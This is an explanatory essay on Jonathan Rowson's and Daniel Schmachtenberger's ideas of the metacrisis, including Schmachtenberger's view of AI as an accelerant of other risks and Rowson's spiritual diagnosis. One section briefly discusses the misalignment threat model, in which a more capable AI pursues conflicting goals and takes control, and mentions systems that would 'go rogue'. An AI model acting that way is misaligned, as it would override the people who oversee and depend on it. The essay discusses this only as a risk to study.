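# Jonathan Rowson and Daniel Schmachtenberger on the metacrisis and AI

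## The two men, their circle and the word "metacrisis"

"Metacrisis" is a name for the supposed common source of the world's major crises, including climate change, the threat of nuclear war and the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). People who use the word think these crises are hard to solve piecemeal because their common source keeps producing them, but they disagree about what that source is. Two of the word's best-known users are Jonathan Rowson, a Scottish philosopher and chess grandmaster, and Daniel Schmachtenberger, an American analyst of catastrophic risk. Schmachtenberger points to what he calls generator functions, underlying dynamics such as rivalry between states and companies that keep creating catastrophic risks. Rowson points to a shared misreading of reality. Schmachtenberger treats AI as an accelerator of every other risk, while Rowson asks how it affects meaning and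 consciousness.

Rowson came to the subject from chess. He played professionally for years and, according to his biography at Bella Caledonia, held the British title from 2004 to 2006. Between tournaments he earned degrees from Oxford, Harvard and Bristol, including a doctorate on the concept of wisdom. In 2024 he told Nate Hagens, host of The Great Simplification, a podcast about energy and the human predicament, that he had stumbled from one subject to the next without much of a plan. After his studies, he ran the Social Brain Centre at the Royal Society of Arts (RSA), a London body that does public policy research. According to New Republic of the Heart, he published reports on behaviour change, climate change and spirituality during his six years there. Rowson told Hagens that he gradually came to see climate change and spirituality as one subject, since both concern what is really going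 on and how people should live.

That thought led to Perspectiva, a charity that grew out of conversations in late 2015 between Rowson and Tomas Björkman, a Swedish entrepreneur and social theorist. By Perspectiva's own account, one prompt was something Björkman had noticed at retreats he hosted for people working on social change. In the formal meetings they talked about reason and evidence, but in small groups, once they felt free to, they talked about longing, ultimate ends and how they themselves might change. The two founders suspected that this split helped explain why attempts to change whole systems so rarely succeed. Perspectiva's registered purpose is to educate the public about how "complex global challenges" relate to "the inner lives of human beings". It publishes books (seven by the time of the Hagens interview), holds an annual festival and runs "antidebates", public discussions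 that bring in movement, metaphor and feeling alongside argument. Rowson was still chief executive in December 2024, according to *The Future Mind* (2024), the Pari Center's notice for a public conversation with him.

Most of Schmachtenberger's work is spoken rather than written. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Daniel Schmachtenberger*, Fridman introduces him as a founding member of the Consilience Project, which aims to improve public debate. The survey essay *Metacrisis* adds that he and the philosopher Zak Stein co-founded the project and the Civilization Research Institute, and that the two organisations' websites carry much of his writing. The rest of his work consists of long video interviews, some with hundreds of thousands of views. Conversational Leadership lists several, including "The War on Sensemaking" (2019) and "In Search of the Third Attractor" (2022). The third attractor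 is his name for a stable future that is neither collapse nor authoritarian control. He also recorded eight conversations with Hagens between 2022 and 2024. His views are harder to pin down than those of Rowson, who writes at length and with footnotes, because a reader often has to piece them together from hours of unscripted speech.

### The sensemaking scene

Both men belong to a loose network of podcasters, writers and small institutes that discusses civilisational risk, culture and inner development. Its members often describe their work as "sensemaking", which roughly means figuring out what is happening when people no longer trust the usual sources. The term is broad. In the P2P Foundation's *Daniel Schmachtenberger on Better Sensemaking*, the podcaster Jim Rutt lists the topics he and Schmachtenberger covered under that heading in a single talk, including internet algorithms, digital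 addiction, conspiracy theories, education and the history of democracy. Reality Studies' *Explaining Polycrisis and Metacrisis* credits this "sensemaking community" with popularising the word "metacrisis", and counts Rowson, Schmachtenberger and Stein among its leading voices.

Rowson, talking to Hagens, used the scene's other name, the liminal web ("liminal" means on a threshold). Many of its members, he said, manage their daily affairs in the present world while their hearts are already in a different one, so that their concerns drift away from those of everybody else. Some of it does happen in person. The London group Second Renaissance gave over one evening to Schmachtenberger's work, with a structured discussion, half an hour of "authentic relating practice" and then the pub. For another evening, Second Renaissance's *The Metacrisis and Moloch*, the group joined up with people from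 effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out by evidence how to do the most good. The question was whether AI risk, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change share a root cause. ("Moloch" is the scene's nickname for a multipolar trap, a situation in which each party's best move leaves all parties worse off.)

Four other members come up often in the two men's work. Stein argues that the metacrisis is fundamentally an educational failure, because societies no longer pass on the capacities the next generation needs to keep a civilisation going. He is also the closest link between the two men. He founded organisations with Schmachtenberger, and in *Tasting the Pickle*, a long essay on the metacrisis, Rowson (2021) thanks him for comments on the drafts. Hagens left Wall Street to study energy. He argues that modern growth depended on a one-off windfall of fossil fuels and that economies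 built on it cannot keep running as they do.

John Vervaeke, a cognitive scientist, is known for a fifty-hour lecture series on what he calls the meaning crisis, a widespread loss of the sense that life has a point. Rowson is not wholly convinced, and remarked on The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of Currents 041*) that people seemed to him to have too much meaning, if anything, rather than too little. He has far fewer reservations about Iain McGilchrist, a psychiatrist and philosopher. McGilchrist holds that one half of the brain focuses narrowly and breaks things into usable parts, while the other is broadly aware of the whole, and that modern culture has let the first take over. Rowson and McGilchrist produced an RSA publication together in 2013. Perspectiva published McGilchrist's two-volume *The Matter with Things* in 2021, though Rowson plays down its role, saying "we were there to catch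 it when it fell".

These people found institutes together, comment on each other's drafts, publish each other's books and appear on each other's podcasts. This is normal for an intellectual circle, and there is nothing wrong with it. But when five or six members agree that a metacrisis exists, their agreement is much weaker evidence than five or six independent diagnoses would be.

### Where the word came from

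The idea of a metacrisis is older than the word. In a 1970 document, the Club of Rome, which later commissioned *The Limits to Growth*, listed 49 "continuous critical problems" facing humanity. It argued that dividing reality into separate problems had created a new one, a "meta-system of problems" that nobody could solve with the usual concepts. Rowson traces the idea to this document.

The next term was "polycrisis", which Edgar Morin and Anne Brigitte Kern coined in their 1999 book *Homeland Earth*. In a polycrisis, several systems fail together and the combined harm exceeds the sum of the separate harms. The Cascade Institute, a research centre that has tried to make the concept precise, requires at least three interacting systemic risks that could cause a runaway failure of the Earth's natural and social systems. The crises need not share a cause, and may start separately and then make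 one another worse. Rowson's example is the Covid-19 pandemic, in which governments closed schools and businesses to protect health, everyone felt the effects, and it became hard to say where anyone could intervene without making something else worse. The historian Adam Tooze popularised the term, and the *Financial Times* chose it as the word to sum up 2022.

The word "metacrisis" adds the claim that something underlies the crises. The paper *Metacrisis* found only a handful of academic uses before 2010, all of them narrow, such as an article that applied the word to political stalemates in the Middle East. The first broad use it identifies is in a 2011 paper by Lane and van der Leeuw, *Innovation, Sustainability and ICT*, which argued that the financial, energy and climate crises "share a common origin" in the way society organises innovation. The 2011 paper argued that governments and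 companies had made innovation-driven growth their overriding goal and were not looking hard enough at what it produced. This resembles Schmachtenberger's later complaint that market incentives push AI companies to be first rather than careful.

In 2015 the word appeared in a quite different setting, the anthology *Metatheory for the 21st Century*. The book came out of a series of conferences between followers of integral theory and critical realism. Integral theory is Ken Wilber's attempt to fit the inner and outer sides of life into a single framework. Critical realism is Roy Bhaskar's philosophy of the real structures beneath observable events. The book's introduction considers "polycrisis" but prefers "metacrisis". It argues that the "exterior" crises of politics, economics and ecology take place inside an "interior" context of worldviews, religion and psychology, and that nobody can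 understand the crises without understanding that context.

A year later the theologian John Milbank and the political theorist Adrian Pabst published *The Politics of Virtue*, which diagnosed a "meta-crisis of liberalism". They use the word in another sense, for a system that undermines itself by taking its own defining features too far. As Rowson summarises their examples, too much democracy weakens the undemocratic institutions that keep a democracy stable, and capital that moves too freely becomes detached from the material economy it is supposed to represent.

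The 2015 and 2016 books seem to have arrived at the term independently, which *Metacrisis* calls "a logical convergence of ideas". That seems generous, since "meta-" is an easy prefix to choose, particularly for people who already call their work metatheory. The two books and the 2011 paper share the word and the idea that something lies deeper, but one traces the problem to how innovation is organised, another calls for putting the inner life back into the analysis, and the third is a critique of liberalism.

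Stein brought the word to a wider public. He had taken part in the metatheory conferences and contributed a chapter to the anthology. He later wrote *Education in a Time Between Worlds* and then an article whose title, *Education is the Metacrisis*, states its argument. *Metacrisis* concludes that Schmachtenberger picked the word up from this tradition, given his long-standing interest in integral theory and his work with Stein. This is a plausible inference from who worked with whom. If it is right, Schmachtenberger took a word that its earlier users had chosen to include the inner life and applied it to incentives and competition.

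Rowson writes in *Prefixing the World*, a 2023 Perspectiva essay, that he first came across the term "metacrisis" in Milbank and Pabst. He quotes a review of their book by Rowan Williams, the former Archbishop of Canterbury, about systems that "stagger from one crisis to another" without seeing what subverts them. Few others in the scene treat Milbank and Pabst as an influence. So the two men probably got the word from different places, where it had different meanings.

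For a while Rowson did not like the word "metacrisis". *Tasting the Pickle* distinguishes ten senses of it and uses several spellings (metacrisis, meta-crisis, meta crisis and meta/crisis) to keep them apart. He told Rutt that the essay grew out of frustration with the term. He said that to the general public it sounds like a double negative, a gloomy noun with an obscure prefix, and he doubted that there was any such thing as *the* metacrisis. Two years later, after "polycrisis" had gone mainstream and he had noticed himself bristling at it, he was calling the idea of metacrisis "worth fighting for". He objected that "polycrisis" presents a world of malfunctioning systems as if from outside and leaves out what goes on inside and between people. In Resilience's *The problem with 'polycrisis'* (2023), the newsletter writer Andrew says Rowson persuaded him that the two words have different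 effects on people's sense that they can act. But writers can use the older word, "polycrisis", without ignoring the inner life. *The social pathology of polycrisis* (Purdey, 2025) keeps the term and still finds that the root causes are "both material and ideational".

In the same essay Rowson says that Schmachtenberger uses "metacrisis" "slightly differently". *Metacrisis* distinguishes the two men more sharply. It sorts theories of the metacrisis into those that stress inner causes, such as Rowson's, and those that stress outer ones, such as Schmachtenberger's, though it also suggests that the two can complement each other. The Civilization Research Institute's own definition, which Reality Studies quotes, gives some support to Rowson's "slightly". It describes a pattern connecting all the risks but also includes "the human experience" and people's growing confusion about what they are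 facing. However, the institute dates the metacrisis from the invention of nuclear weapons, which is much more what one would expect from Schmachtenberger. The two men disagree about whether inner or outer causes come first, but neither denies that both exist.

### What the two men have done together

Rowson and Schmachtenberger have shared at least one public event. In 2024, Hagens asked Rowson whether he ever discussed the metacrisis with people who live near him. Rowson said he had hosted an event with Schmachtenberger in London, and a couple of his neighbours came. Some thought Schmachtenberger was brilliant, an "amazing galaxy brain", while others said "he made no sense to me whatsoever". Hagens said he had heard similarly mixed reactions. Rowson didn't give the event's date, venue, title or subject, so the story is evidence of little more than that the two men know each other and that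 some listeners find Schmachtenberger hard to follow.

Civilization Emerging's *The Psychological Drivers of the Metacrisis* lists Schmachtenberger, McGilchrist and Vervaeke as the speakers in a September 2023 conversation at Merton College, Oxford. Rowson was not on stage, but he released a short commentary on the conversation that December, according to a viewer's blog post of the same name (2023).

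The other traceable contact between them is in writing, and it is mostly Rowson using Schmachtenberger's ideas. Perspectiva's statement of its ten premises borrows his description of the world system as self-terminating, meaning that it will destroy itself if it continues as it is, and Rowson's lecture slides quote him on the same point. Rowson also told Hagens that a chess player's real ability is seeing what matters in a position, rather than calculating far ahead, and gave Schmachtenberger as an example of someone who can look at the world that way.

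In *Tasting the Pickle*, however, Rowson questions Schmachtenberger's "hard fork hypothesis", the claim that civilisation will either evolve into something more resilient and better coordinated or collapse, with no muddling through in between. Rowson agrees that a world in which some things go very well and others very badly is probably unstable. But he can imagine at least one other outcome, a system that becomes more resilient by becoming less complex, and he points out that nobody has data that would show whether a fork is approaching. He was unsure whether to call the hypothesis an axiom, a useful heuristic or "an article of faith".

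## Schmachtenberger: AI speeds up every other risk

Schmachtenberger expects a fork because of what he thinks drives civilisation. In May 2023, he explained how AI fits into this view in *Artificial Intelligence and the Superorganism*, a conversation of more than three hours with Hagens on the podcast The Great Simplification. OpenAI had released ChatGPT six months earlier, and its rivals were rushing to release their own systems. The two men had met a few years before in Washington, where Hagens wanted to discuss energy and money and Schmachtenberger wanted to discuss dangerous new technology. In the podcast, they tried to connect the two subjects.

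The starting point was Hagens's idea of the world economy as a "superorganism". Families, companies and states all pursue income, and together they turn energy and materials into growth. Nobody is in charge, and the market that steers the economy doesn't account for the damage. Schmachtenberger agreed with most of this but thought growth was a symptom of "narrow goal-achieving". People pursue goals that help a particular group, over a particular period, by a particular measure, and whatever the goal leaves out gets harmed. Growth follows because a surplus helps with nearly any goal, and when one party builds up a surplus, its rivals feel less secure and have to do the same.

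Three generator functions run through the conversation. The first is rivalry, which rewards whoever gets ahead and punishes whoever holds back. The second is exponential technology, which makes each round of the contest more dangerous than the last. The third is an economy that uses up the soil, fish and forests it depends on faster than they can recover. Each makes the others worse. People wrecked their surroundings long before industry, but only locally. Now industrial supply chains can damage the whole biosphere, and nuclear weapons can destroy a civilisation in an afternoon. Schmachtenberger thinks these drivers "over-determine failure", so preventing an AI disaster would do nothing about engineered pandemics or dying oceans.

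### Intelligence without wisdom

Schmachtenberger defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. Wisdom is harder to define, but he ties it to seeing wholes and to restraint, and says people need it to judge which goals are worth achieving. He gives the example of an agency that fights world hunger, whose budget and leaders' jobs depend on how many people it feeds. Fertilisers and pesticides raise that number, but they also ruin topsoil, kill pollinators and create dead zones in the sea. This can happen without anyone in the agency being wicked, because it is much easier to work out how to hit a target than to work out everything else that hitting it will do.

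He then argues that competition favours the narrow goal. In a thought experiment about the invention of the plough, one people refuses to castrate and whip an animal whose spirit it reveres. Its neighbours are willing to do so, and they grow more food, have more children, get through bad winters and eventually win the wars. A technology that gives this kind of advantage becomes "obligate", meaning that everyone must adopt it or lose.

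Schmachtenberger thinks restraint can survive if a whole group binds itself to it, and he sees the Sabbath as an example. Without it, some people would work seven days a week and pull ahead until everybody else had to do the same, so religious law banned work on one day. The example is good but awkward for him, because the law bound only those who kept it, and they lived for many centuries among neighbours who didn't. Elsewhere in the conversation he says that cultures which planned seven generations ahead were going to lose in war "every time". The Sabbath suggests that some kinds of restraint are less of a disadvantage than that, or bring benefits of their own.

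### Two firms in a trap

Restraint loses because of the multipolar trap. In the example below, which uses invented numbers, two AI firms each choose either to be careful, testing thoroughly and releasing late, or to be fast. Higher numbers are better, and Firm A's result comes first.

| | Firm B is careful | Firm B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Firm A is fast** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

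If Firm B is careful, Firm A gets 3 by being careful too and 4 by being fast. If B is fast, A gets 0 by being careful and 1 by being fast. A therefore goes fast whatever it expects B to do, and B reasons the same way. Both end up with 1 when both could have had 3, and neither could have done better by changing only its own choice.

The hope of winning (4 beats 3) and the fear of losing (1 beats 0) both favor going fast. Schmachtenberger's solution is agreement, which he thinks is feasible within a country and very hard between countries. Within a country, the state can fine firms for going fast. With a fine of 2, a lone fast firm gets 2 instead of 4, and two fast firms get −1 each instead of 1, so being careful is better whatever the other firm does.

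Nobody can fine a great power, but its leaders can change their minds about what winning is worth. Schmachtenberger's example is nuclear deterrence, under which both sides came to see that "winning equals losing". Suppose there is no fine, but the lone fast firm gets 2 instead of 4 because its unsafe system would hurt its owner too. Each firm then does best to be careful if the other is careful, but still does best to be fast if the other is fast. The deal therefore holds only if each side can tell that the other isn't racing in secret, which Schmachtenberger says is the tricky part with AI.

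The table leaves out that real firms deal with one another repeatedly and answer to customers, staff and courts. The political economist Elinor Ostrom also documented communities that kept such bargains for generations. Schmachtenberger's partial reply is that markets also select who competes. People who see mostly opportunity move first, earn the revenue and pay for the lobbyists, while those who study the risks and conclude that a product shouldn't exist have nothing to sell. Limited liability makes this worse, since the company pays the fine and its directors keep their gains. He pointed to OpenAI and Anthropic, which were both founded with safety as a stated purpose and were soon competing to release models. He was right about the competition, though he was careless with some details, such as wrongly calling OpenAI a wholly owned subsidiary of Microsoft.

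### Why AI is unlike other technologies

The argument so far would apply to any powerful technology, but Schmachtenberger thinks AI is special because it combines with all the others. A nuclear weapon doesn't make its owner better at biology, whereas computation, and AI above all, can improve drones, drugs, propaganda, financial trading, nuclear weapons and the chips that run the next AI system. Military planners call a technology "dual use" when it has both civilian and military applications, and he calls AI "omni use". A company that builds AI for one good purpose also makes many other purposes easier for everybody to achieve. For example, it might build a model to search for medicines, and someone else could use the same ability to search for poisons.

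This is why he separates AI from other dangers. Pandemics, pollution and war are risks within the metacrisis, but AI in ordinary use, he says, "is an accelerant to all of them". This can happen even if AI stays under control and does exactly what companies, armies and governments ask, because they will ask for more of what they already want.

His environmental example is mining. Some deposits stay in the ground because extracting them costs slightly more than the metal would sell for. If AI makes extraction more efficient, those deposits become profitable and companies dig them up. Economists call this kind of effect the Jevons paradox, in which greater efficiency increases total use of a resource. Hagens said that since 1990 energy efficiency had risen by 36% and energy use by 63%.

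Those figures are weaker evidence than the two men seem to think. If efficiency means output per unit of energy, output must have grown by a factor of about 2.2 (1.36 times 1.63). Producing that much at 1990 efficiency would have taken 122% more energy than in 1990, but the actual increase was 63%. The paradox holds only if the efficiency gains caused so much of the extra output that the world would have used less energy without them. Population growth and rising incomes in poorer countries would have pushed energy use up anyway. The mining example describes a real mechanism, but its size is an open question, and neither man estimates it.

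The larger claim has a similar gap. A technology that speeds up everything also speeds up vaccines, better batteries and the detection of illegal logging. Schmachtenberger himself lists cancer treatment, fusion and crops that store more carbon among the things AI could help with. His conclusion that AI makes matters worse overall holds only if harm grows faster than repair. He expects this for two reasons. The people who profit from AI don't pay for the damage, and one irreversible catastrophe would wipe out any number of gains, since a cure for cancer wouldn't help people who die in an engineered pandemic. The second reason is stronger, but it depends on how likely such a catastrophe is and how much AI adds to the odds, and he puts no numbers on either.

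### The third attractor

In the study of complex systems, an attractor is a state that a system tends to move towards. Schmachtenberger thinks civilisation currently has two, and both are bad. He expects a run of catastrophes if competing markets and states keep using AI as they do now. A central AI that tracked every hidden cost and managed the economy accordingly could stop the race, but it would create a single point of failure with nothing to check its power. Whoever captured it would rule everyone, an outcome he calls dystopia.

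The third attractor would have to coordinate the world well enough to prevent catastrophe while keeping power divided. Schmachtenberger imagines a new form of "collective intelligence", his term for systems such as markets and democracies that combine many people's judgments into decisions. AI would support it roughly as the printing press supported democracy. He says anyone designing a democracy from scratch today would consider secure digital identity, voting from home, ways to prove where information came from, and AI that gathers what citizens know and want. He also hopes such tools could preserve some of a small group's trust and mutual knowledge in a society of millions.

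This is more a list of requirements than a plan. He says little about who would build such a system, or why states that profit from the present one would let it grow. Calling it an attractor also claims too much, since he has shown only that it would be desirable, not that anything pulls the world towards it. He was frank with Hagens about the odds, saying "it doesn't look good" given who holds the money and how fast the technology moves.

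Schmachtenberger also argues that anyone building advanced AI would need to aim for "the thriving of all life in perpetuity", because a system built for anything narrower would eventually sacrifice what its goal left out. No company or government meets that standard. It's hard to see how anyone could check whether a group had met it, since he denies that any list of measures can capture what matters.

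### How this differs from fear of a takeover

Many AI safety researchers worry more specifically about misalignment, the risk that an AI system more capable than people will pursue goals that conflict with theirs and take control. On The Great Simplification (2025), the AI developer Connor Leahy asked who would win if a more intelligent species wanted humanity's resources. Schmachtenberger takes this danger seriously, and in 2023 he described it at length and recommended the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn of it. But he treats takeover as one risk within the metacrisis, alongside pandemics and ecological collapse.

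If engineers solved alignment tomorrow, so that every AI system faithfully did what its owner wanted, someone worried mainly about takeover would consider most of the danger gone. Schmachtenberger's view implies that the danger might have grown, because each army and company would have a more reliable tool for its own narrow ends. He describes markets and states together as a superintelligence that already exists, runs on human beings and is badly aligned with their interests.

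People who put takeover first reply, reasonably, that extinction would make all the other problems irrelevant. *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026), a contributor's essay for Imagining the Digital Future, makes this point and calls for an international ban on developing more powerful systems. It also allows that people might lose control gradually, without a sudden revolt by a machine, which is much closer to Schmachtenberger's view. Hagens seems to have moved toward the takeover-first position. Introducing Nate Soares, who opposes building superintelligence, on The Great Simplification (2025), he called extinction by AI "arguably the widest boundary risk" that the technology creates. (Hagens and Schmachtenberger call a view "wide boundary" if it counts effects on everyone and everything, including the future.) Timing matters too, because if takeover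 is likely within ten years, it deserves most of the attention now, even if Schmachtenberger is right about the deeper causes.

In *Metacrisis and AI governance*, Jonah Wilberg (2025) tried to bring together metacrisis theory and AI governance, the study of how institutions should manage AI. His slides date both fields to about 2018. He thinks metacrisis theory has most to offer on strategy, the work of understanding threats and deciding which to study first. Wilberg acknowledges that governance researchers already worry about races between companies, but he wants them to pay more attention to how a failure in one system spreads to others. He also wants them to treat civilisation itself as misaligned, with AI as its latest and most powerful instrument.

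AI governance has concentrated on preventing an uncoordinated race. Wilberg's most useful suggestion, which concerns the third attractor, is to give equal weight to preventing authoritarian control. The two aims can conflict. A world body that controlled every advanced chip could stop a race, but it would also give great power to anyone who seized it.

Effective altruists had argued about Schmachtenberger before this, and several were doubtful. One agreed that people underrate coordination problems but thought "crisis" an odd word for something as old as history. The same critic objected that reforming broken institutions requires working ones, and preferred to find the institutions that still function and expand them. Another objected that technology has also given people new ways to coordinate, such as phones and the internet. Others wanted a specific problem matched with a specific remedy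 and a way to tell whether it was working, which is possible with a change of voting system but not with rethinking the nature of money.

Schmachtenberger's defenders replied that a remedy can do what it was designed to do and still achieve nothing if the systems around it are failing. That is fair, but it leaves open what to do instead. The catch-22 seems to me the more serious problem.

 2023's conversation gave no way round it.

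### What has happened since

Schmachtenberger returned to AI with Hagens in July 2024. Civilization Emerging's *The Wide Boundary Impacts of AI with Daniel Schmachtenberger* summarises his view that AI's current path leads to ecological destruction rather than restoration. He also argued on The Great Simplification (2024) that if a technology has a real chance of causing irreversible catastrophe, its makers should have to prove it safe. At present the public has to prove harm, as with leaded petrol, which regulators restricted only after it had harmed people everywhere.

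The rule would reverse the advantage that reckless firms enjoy, but it is hard to reconcile with his 2023 statement that nobody can prove they have foreseen every consequence of a technology. Applied strictly, the rule would block almost any powerful technology. A workable version needs a threshold for how much evidence of safety is enough, and most of the argument would be about where to set it.

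These conversations from 2023 and 2024 remain his fullest treatment of AI, but they are dated in one respect. In 2023 he treated most AI as a tool and reserved the word "agent" for a future general intelligence. Companies now sell systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, so the line between a tool that speeds up its owner's plans and an agent with plans of its own is less clear.

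Most of the discussion in 2025 and 2026 came from Hagens and his other guests. In *A Country of Geniuses*, Hagens (2026) took up Carl Sagan's idea of technological adolescence, the stage at which a species can destroy its world but can't yet reliably restrain itself. Schmachtenberger describes the same problem as a gap between intelligence and wisdom. A month later, Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology joked on The Great Simplification (2026) that the US and China had signed an AI agreement after their researchers shared evidence that the systems would go rogue. The imagined agreement closely follows Schmachtenberger's proposal, in which both sides see that even the winner would lose and then agree on limits.

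The real diplomacy of 2026 has gone less smoothly. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Eleven days earlier, the US president had told foreign leaders that his government opposed robust regulation of any kind, as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

This looks roughly like the trap, though unlike the two firms in the table, the US and Britain aren't equals. The US is home to most of the leading AI companies and would give up far more than Britain by slowing down. American policy also seems driven more by hope of winning than by fear of losing. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, an essay strongly critical of Donald Trump, describes the aim as "dominance". Inspectors who could catch cheats would ease a government's fear of falling behind but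 wouldn't reduce its desire for dominance.

Schmachtenberger's confidence in enforcement at home also looks less justified, because he assumed that a state can bind its own companies, which is true only if it wants to. Dispatches recounts that Trump removed barriers to AI development in January 2025. When Congress declined to ban the states from regulating AI for ten years, he tried to stop them by executive order that December. Yet by March 2026, with elections coming and voters uneasy, he was accepting some regulation on the points that worried the public most. Public opinion had made going fast politically riskier for him at home, but by November it had not shifted his position enough for him to welcome strong rules abroad.

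## Rowson: the crisis is a misreading of reality

Rowson starts from what people want, rather than from competition as Schmachtenberger does. He thinks something like a delusion about what is real and what is worth having underlies the world's crises. He likes a passage in Robert Pirsig's *Zen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance* about people who tear down a factory but keep the way of thinking that produced it, and soon have another factory. Rowson thinks most efforts at "systems change" similarly reproduce what they set out to replace, and he calls much of the talk about it "frankly bogus".

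Rowson makes the argument in two long essays. *Tasting the Pickle* (2021) breaks the idea of metacrisis into parts, and *Prefixing the World* (2023) combines them into a single diagnosis.

### Four kinds of metacrisis

Rowson wrote *Tasting the Pickle* during the Covid lockdowns of 2020. The pickle is his metaphor for the state of the world, since to be "in a pickle" is to be stuck, and the condiment combines several strong flavours in one taste. He divides the world's situation into layers. The pandemic was a reckoning because it made people notice what they depend on. Climate change is an emergency, which calls for speed. Politics and economics are in crisis, which calls for judgement because things could still go either way. Underneath are the metacrises, which concern who is supposed to act and with what understanding, since declaring an emergency does little good if nobody is in a position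 to respond.

Rowson sorts the essay's ten senses of metacrisis, which he calls "flavours", into four kinds. The socio-emotional kind is the lack of a workable "we". For example, campaigners say we must leave nearly all the remaining coal in the ground. To someone on Tuvalu, a low-lying island state, this is a matter of staying above water. An official in a coal-rich part of rural India, where millions of families are short of energy, may see it differently. Both can reason well and still disagree, and Rowson sees no mechanism for settling it that both would accept.

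The educational kind is a failure to learn what the times require. Schools teach to the test, judge themselves by admissions and aim to get pupils into jobs. Each practice makes sense to a parent or a head teacher, but Rowson thinks together they sustain ways of living that are "destructive in aggregate".

The epistemic kind covers ways of knowing that defeat themselves. For example, people disagree about whether the climate outlook is challenging, grim or apocalyptic, and the disagreement makes the problem harder to deal with, so every account of the problem becomes part of it. Rowson also puts Schmachtenberger's generator functions here, as one of the ten flavours.

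The spiritual kind is a failure of imagination, in which people think with inherited ideas but can't step back and examine them. During the Brexit debate, British politicians and commentators spent months calling proposals democratic or undemocratic, and almost nobody asked what democracy might mean. Rowson calls this failure spiritual because, taken far enough, it keeps people from asking what life as a whole is for.

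The sorting is loose, and the Brexit example would fit just as well under the epistemic heading. But keeping the kinds apart is useful because they call for different work. For example, a better curriculum wouldn't give Tuvalu and India an authority they both trust.

### Tasting instead of mapping

Rowson used to love conceptual maps. He calls himself a "cartological hedonist" in remission, though he includes one last table in the essay. He now distrusts such maps, partly because a map of the whole world gives readers some orientation but seldom shows them where they are. He thinks it also misleads them about who can act. On The Great Simplification, he told Hagens that people used to fixing problems in their own lives assume that a global problem also needs a fixer. He called this "a kind of category error" because there is no world government and nobody can act at that scale. He also thinks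 no grand narrative can fully make sense of itself. He credits this idea to Kurt Gödel, which is a stretch, since Gödel's theorems are about formal systems of arithmetic.

So he asks readers to "taste" their situation instead, by telling the flavours apart, taking them in together, and then asking what they mean for their own lives. He starts with his own life, describing the diabetes he has had since he was six, his father's and brother's schizophrenia, and the missing socks in a house with two young sons. He follows the psychotherapist Carl Rogers, who held that what is most personal is most universal.

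Taste also suggests aesthetic judgement, and here Rowson is thinking as a chess grandmaster. He says a beautiful move usually comes from an unusually accurate grasp of the whole position. That may be so, but a chess player's taste has been corrected by the results of thousands of games, and nobody gets that kind of correction about the state of civilisation. A reader could finish the exercise moved and sure of what to do next, but still be wrong.

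### A multi-faceted delusion

In *Prefixing the World*, his essay for Perspectiva, Rowson defines the metacrisis as "a multi-faceted delusion arising from the spiritual and material exhaustion of modernity". He means that people misunderstand reality, value the wrong things in it and take from it what they shouldn't, which threatens truth, beauty and goodness. He borrows "delusion" from psychiatry but uses it broadly, and compares it with the Christian idea of sin and the Hindu idea of *maya*, or illusion. His plainest examples are planning for endless economic growth on a finite planet and going to war without good reason.

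He prefers the prefix "meta" for three of its meanings. "Within" refers to what he calls interiority, the inner side of human life. He thinks a government's political failure to protect the only liveable planet has a spiritual failure inside it. "Between" refers to connections that people miss, such as the emotional needs that drive consumerism, or the denial of death that he believes underlies inaction on the climate. "Beyond" means getting past the habit of treating everything as a crisis. Read literally, "metacrisis" means "after crisis", and the essay's subtitle ends with the description "not really a crisis at all".

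These meanings rest on Rowson's view that there are three kinds of reality, which he calls systems, souls and society. Systems are the external world of economies, technologies and ecosystems. Souls are people's inner lives. Society is the shared world of language, customs and stories. Driving to work, for instance, involves roads and fuel prices (systems), a liking for privacy or speed (souls) and the belief that a successful adult owns a car (society). If a city builds a tram but does nothing about these preferences and beliefs, few people may take it. Rowson points to similar threefold schemes in Karl Popper, Jürgen Habermas and others. These schemes support his view less than they seem to, because they divide the world differently. Popper's third world, for example, contains theories and arguments rather than society. Rowson concedes that these thinkers "are not all saying the same thing".

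By this measure, he writes, "polycrisis" is "strong on systems, but light on society, and mute on souls". He also thinks the word turns people into spectators waiting for instructions. It describes a mess without suggesting a way out, so in practice it means a permanent crisis. It may also suit those in charge. He quotes Vinay Gupta, who told a seminar at University College London that the word "buries the bodies of systemic failure under the mantle of complexity".

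Much of this depends on the psychological claim that the choice of prefix changes what people feel able to do. Rowson cites the power of "Take Back Control" and "Make America Great Again" as evidence. But those were short, blunt slogans that large campaigns repeated for months, and "metacrisis" is neither short nor blunt. Researchers could easily test the claim by giving two groups the same article with a different prefix in each and seeing which group did more afterwards.

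### What "spiritual" means

Rowson knows the word "spiritual" puts people off, and tells readers who dislike it to think of "our relationship to reality" instead. In his book *Spiritualise* he defined spiritual sensibility as a concern for the fullness of life, which people experience in moments when they feel alive, feel that something matters and find that the world makes sense. None of this requires a creed, and Rowson himself had no religious upbringing. When Hagens asked what he would do with a magic wand, he wished for everyone to have a regular practice of meditation or yoga.

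Rowson warns against two kinds of "spiritual bypassing": using spirituality to dodge psychological or political problems, and ignoring spiritual questions altogether, as he thinks most ruling elites do. He argues that political problems arise in a culture with a spiritual side, and that people who ignore that side will "continue to flounder", but he denies that these problems have spiritual solutions.

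An atheist could agree with most of this so far. But Rowson also writes that the idea of metacrisis is distinctive because it rests on belief in the real effects of an "inherent spiritual quality of the world". A materialist can accept that people have a bad relationship with reality, but not that reality has a spiritual quality which affects events. Rowson's position therefore requires no creed, but it isn't neutral on this question, and it may have become less neutral. Perspectiva (2026) lists his December 2025 essay subtitled "A Journey Towards Idealism". In philosophy, idealism is the view that mind is more fundamental than matter.

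### The flip, the formation and the fun

Rowson summed up his proposed response as "the flip, the formation, and the fun," which became the title of his 2024 conversation with Hagens on The Great Simplification.

The flip is a changed view of reality. The term comes from *The Flip*, a book by the scholar of religion Jeffrey Kripal, who argues that consciousness is a basic feature of the world and can't be reduced to matter. Kripal also takes many apparently paranormal experiences seriously. Rowson thinks intellectual leaders could accept this view within years rather than decades. He offers a milder version for those who won't go that far, in which the flip is a new attitude or culture.

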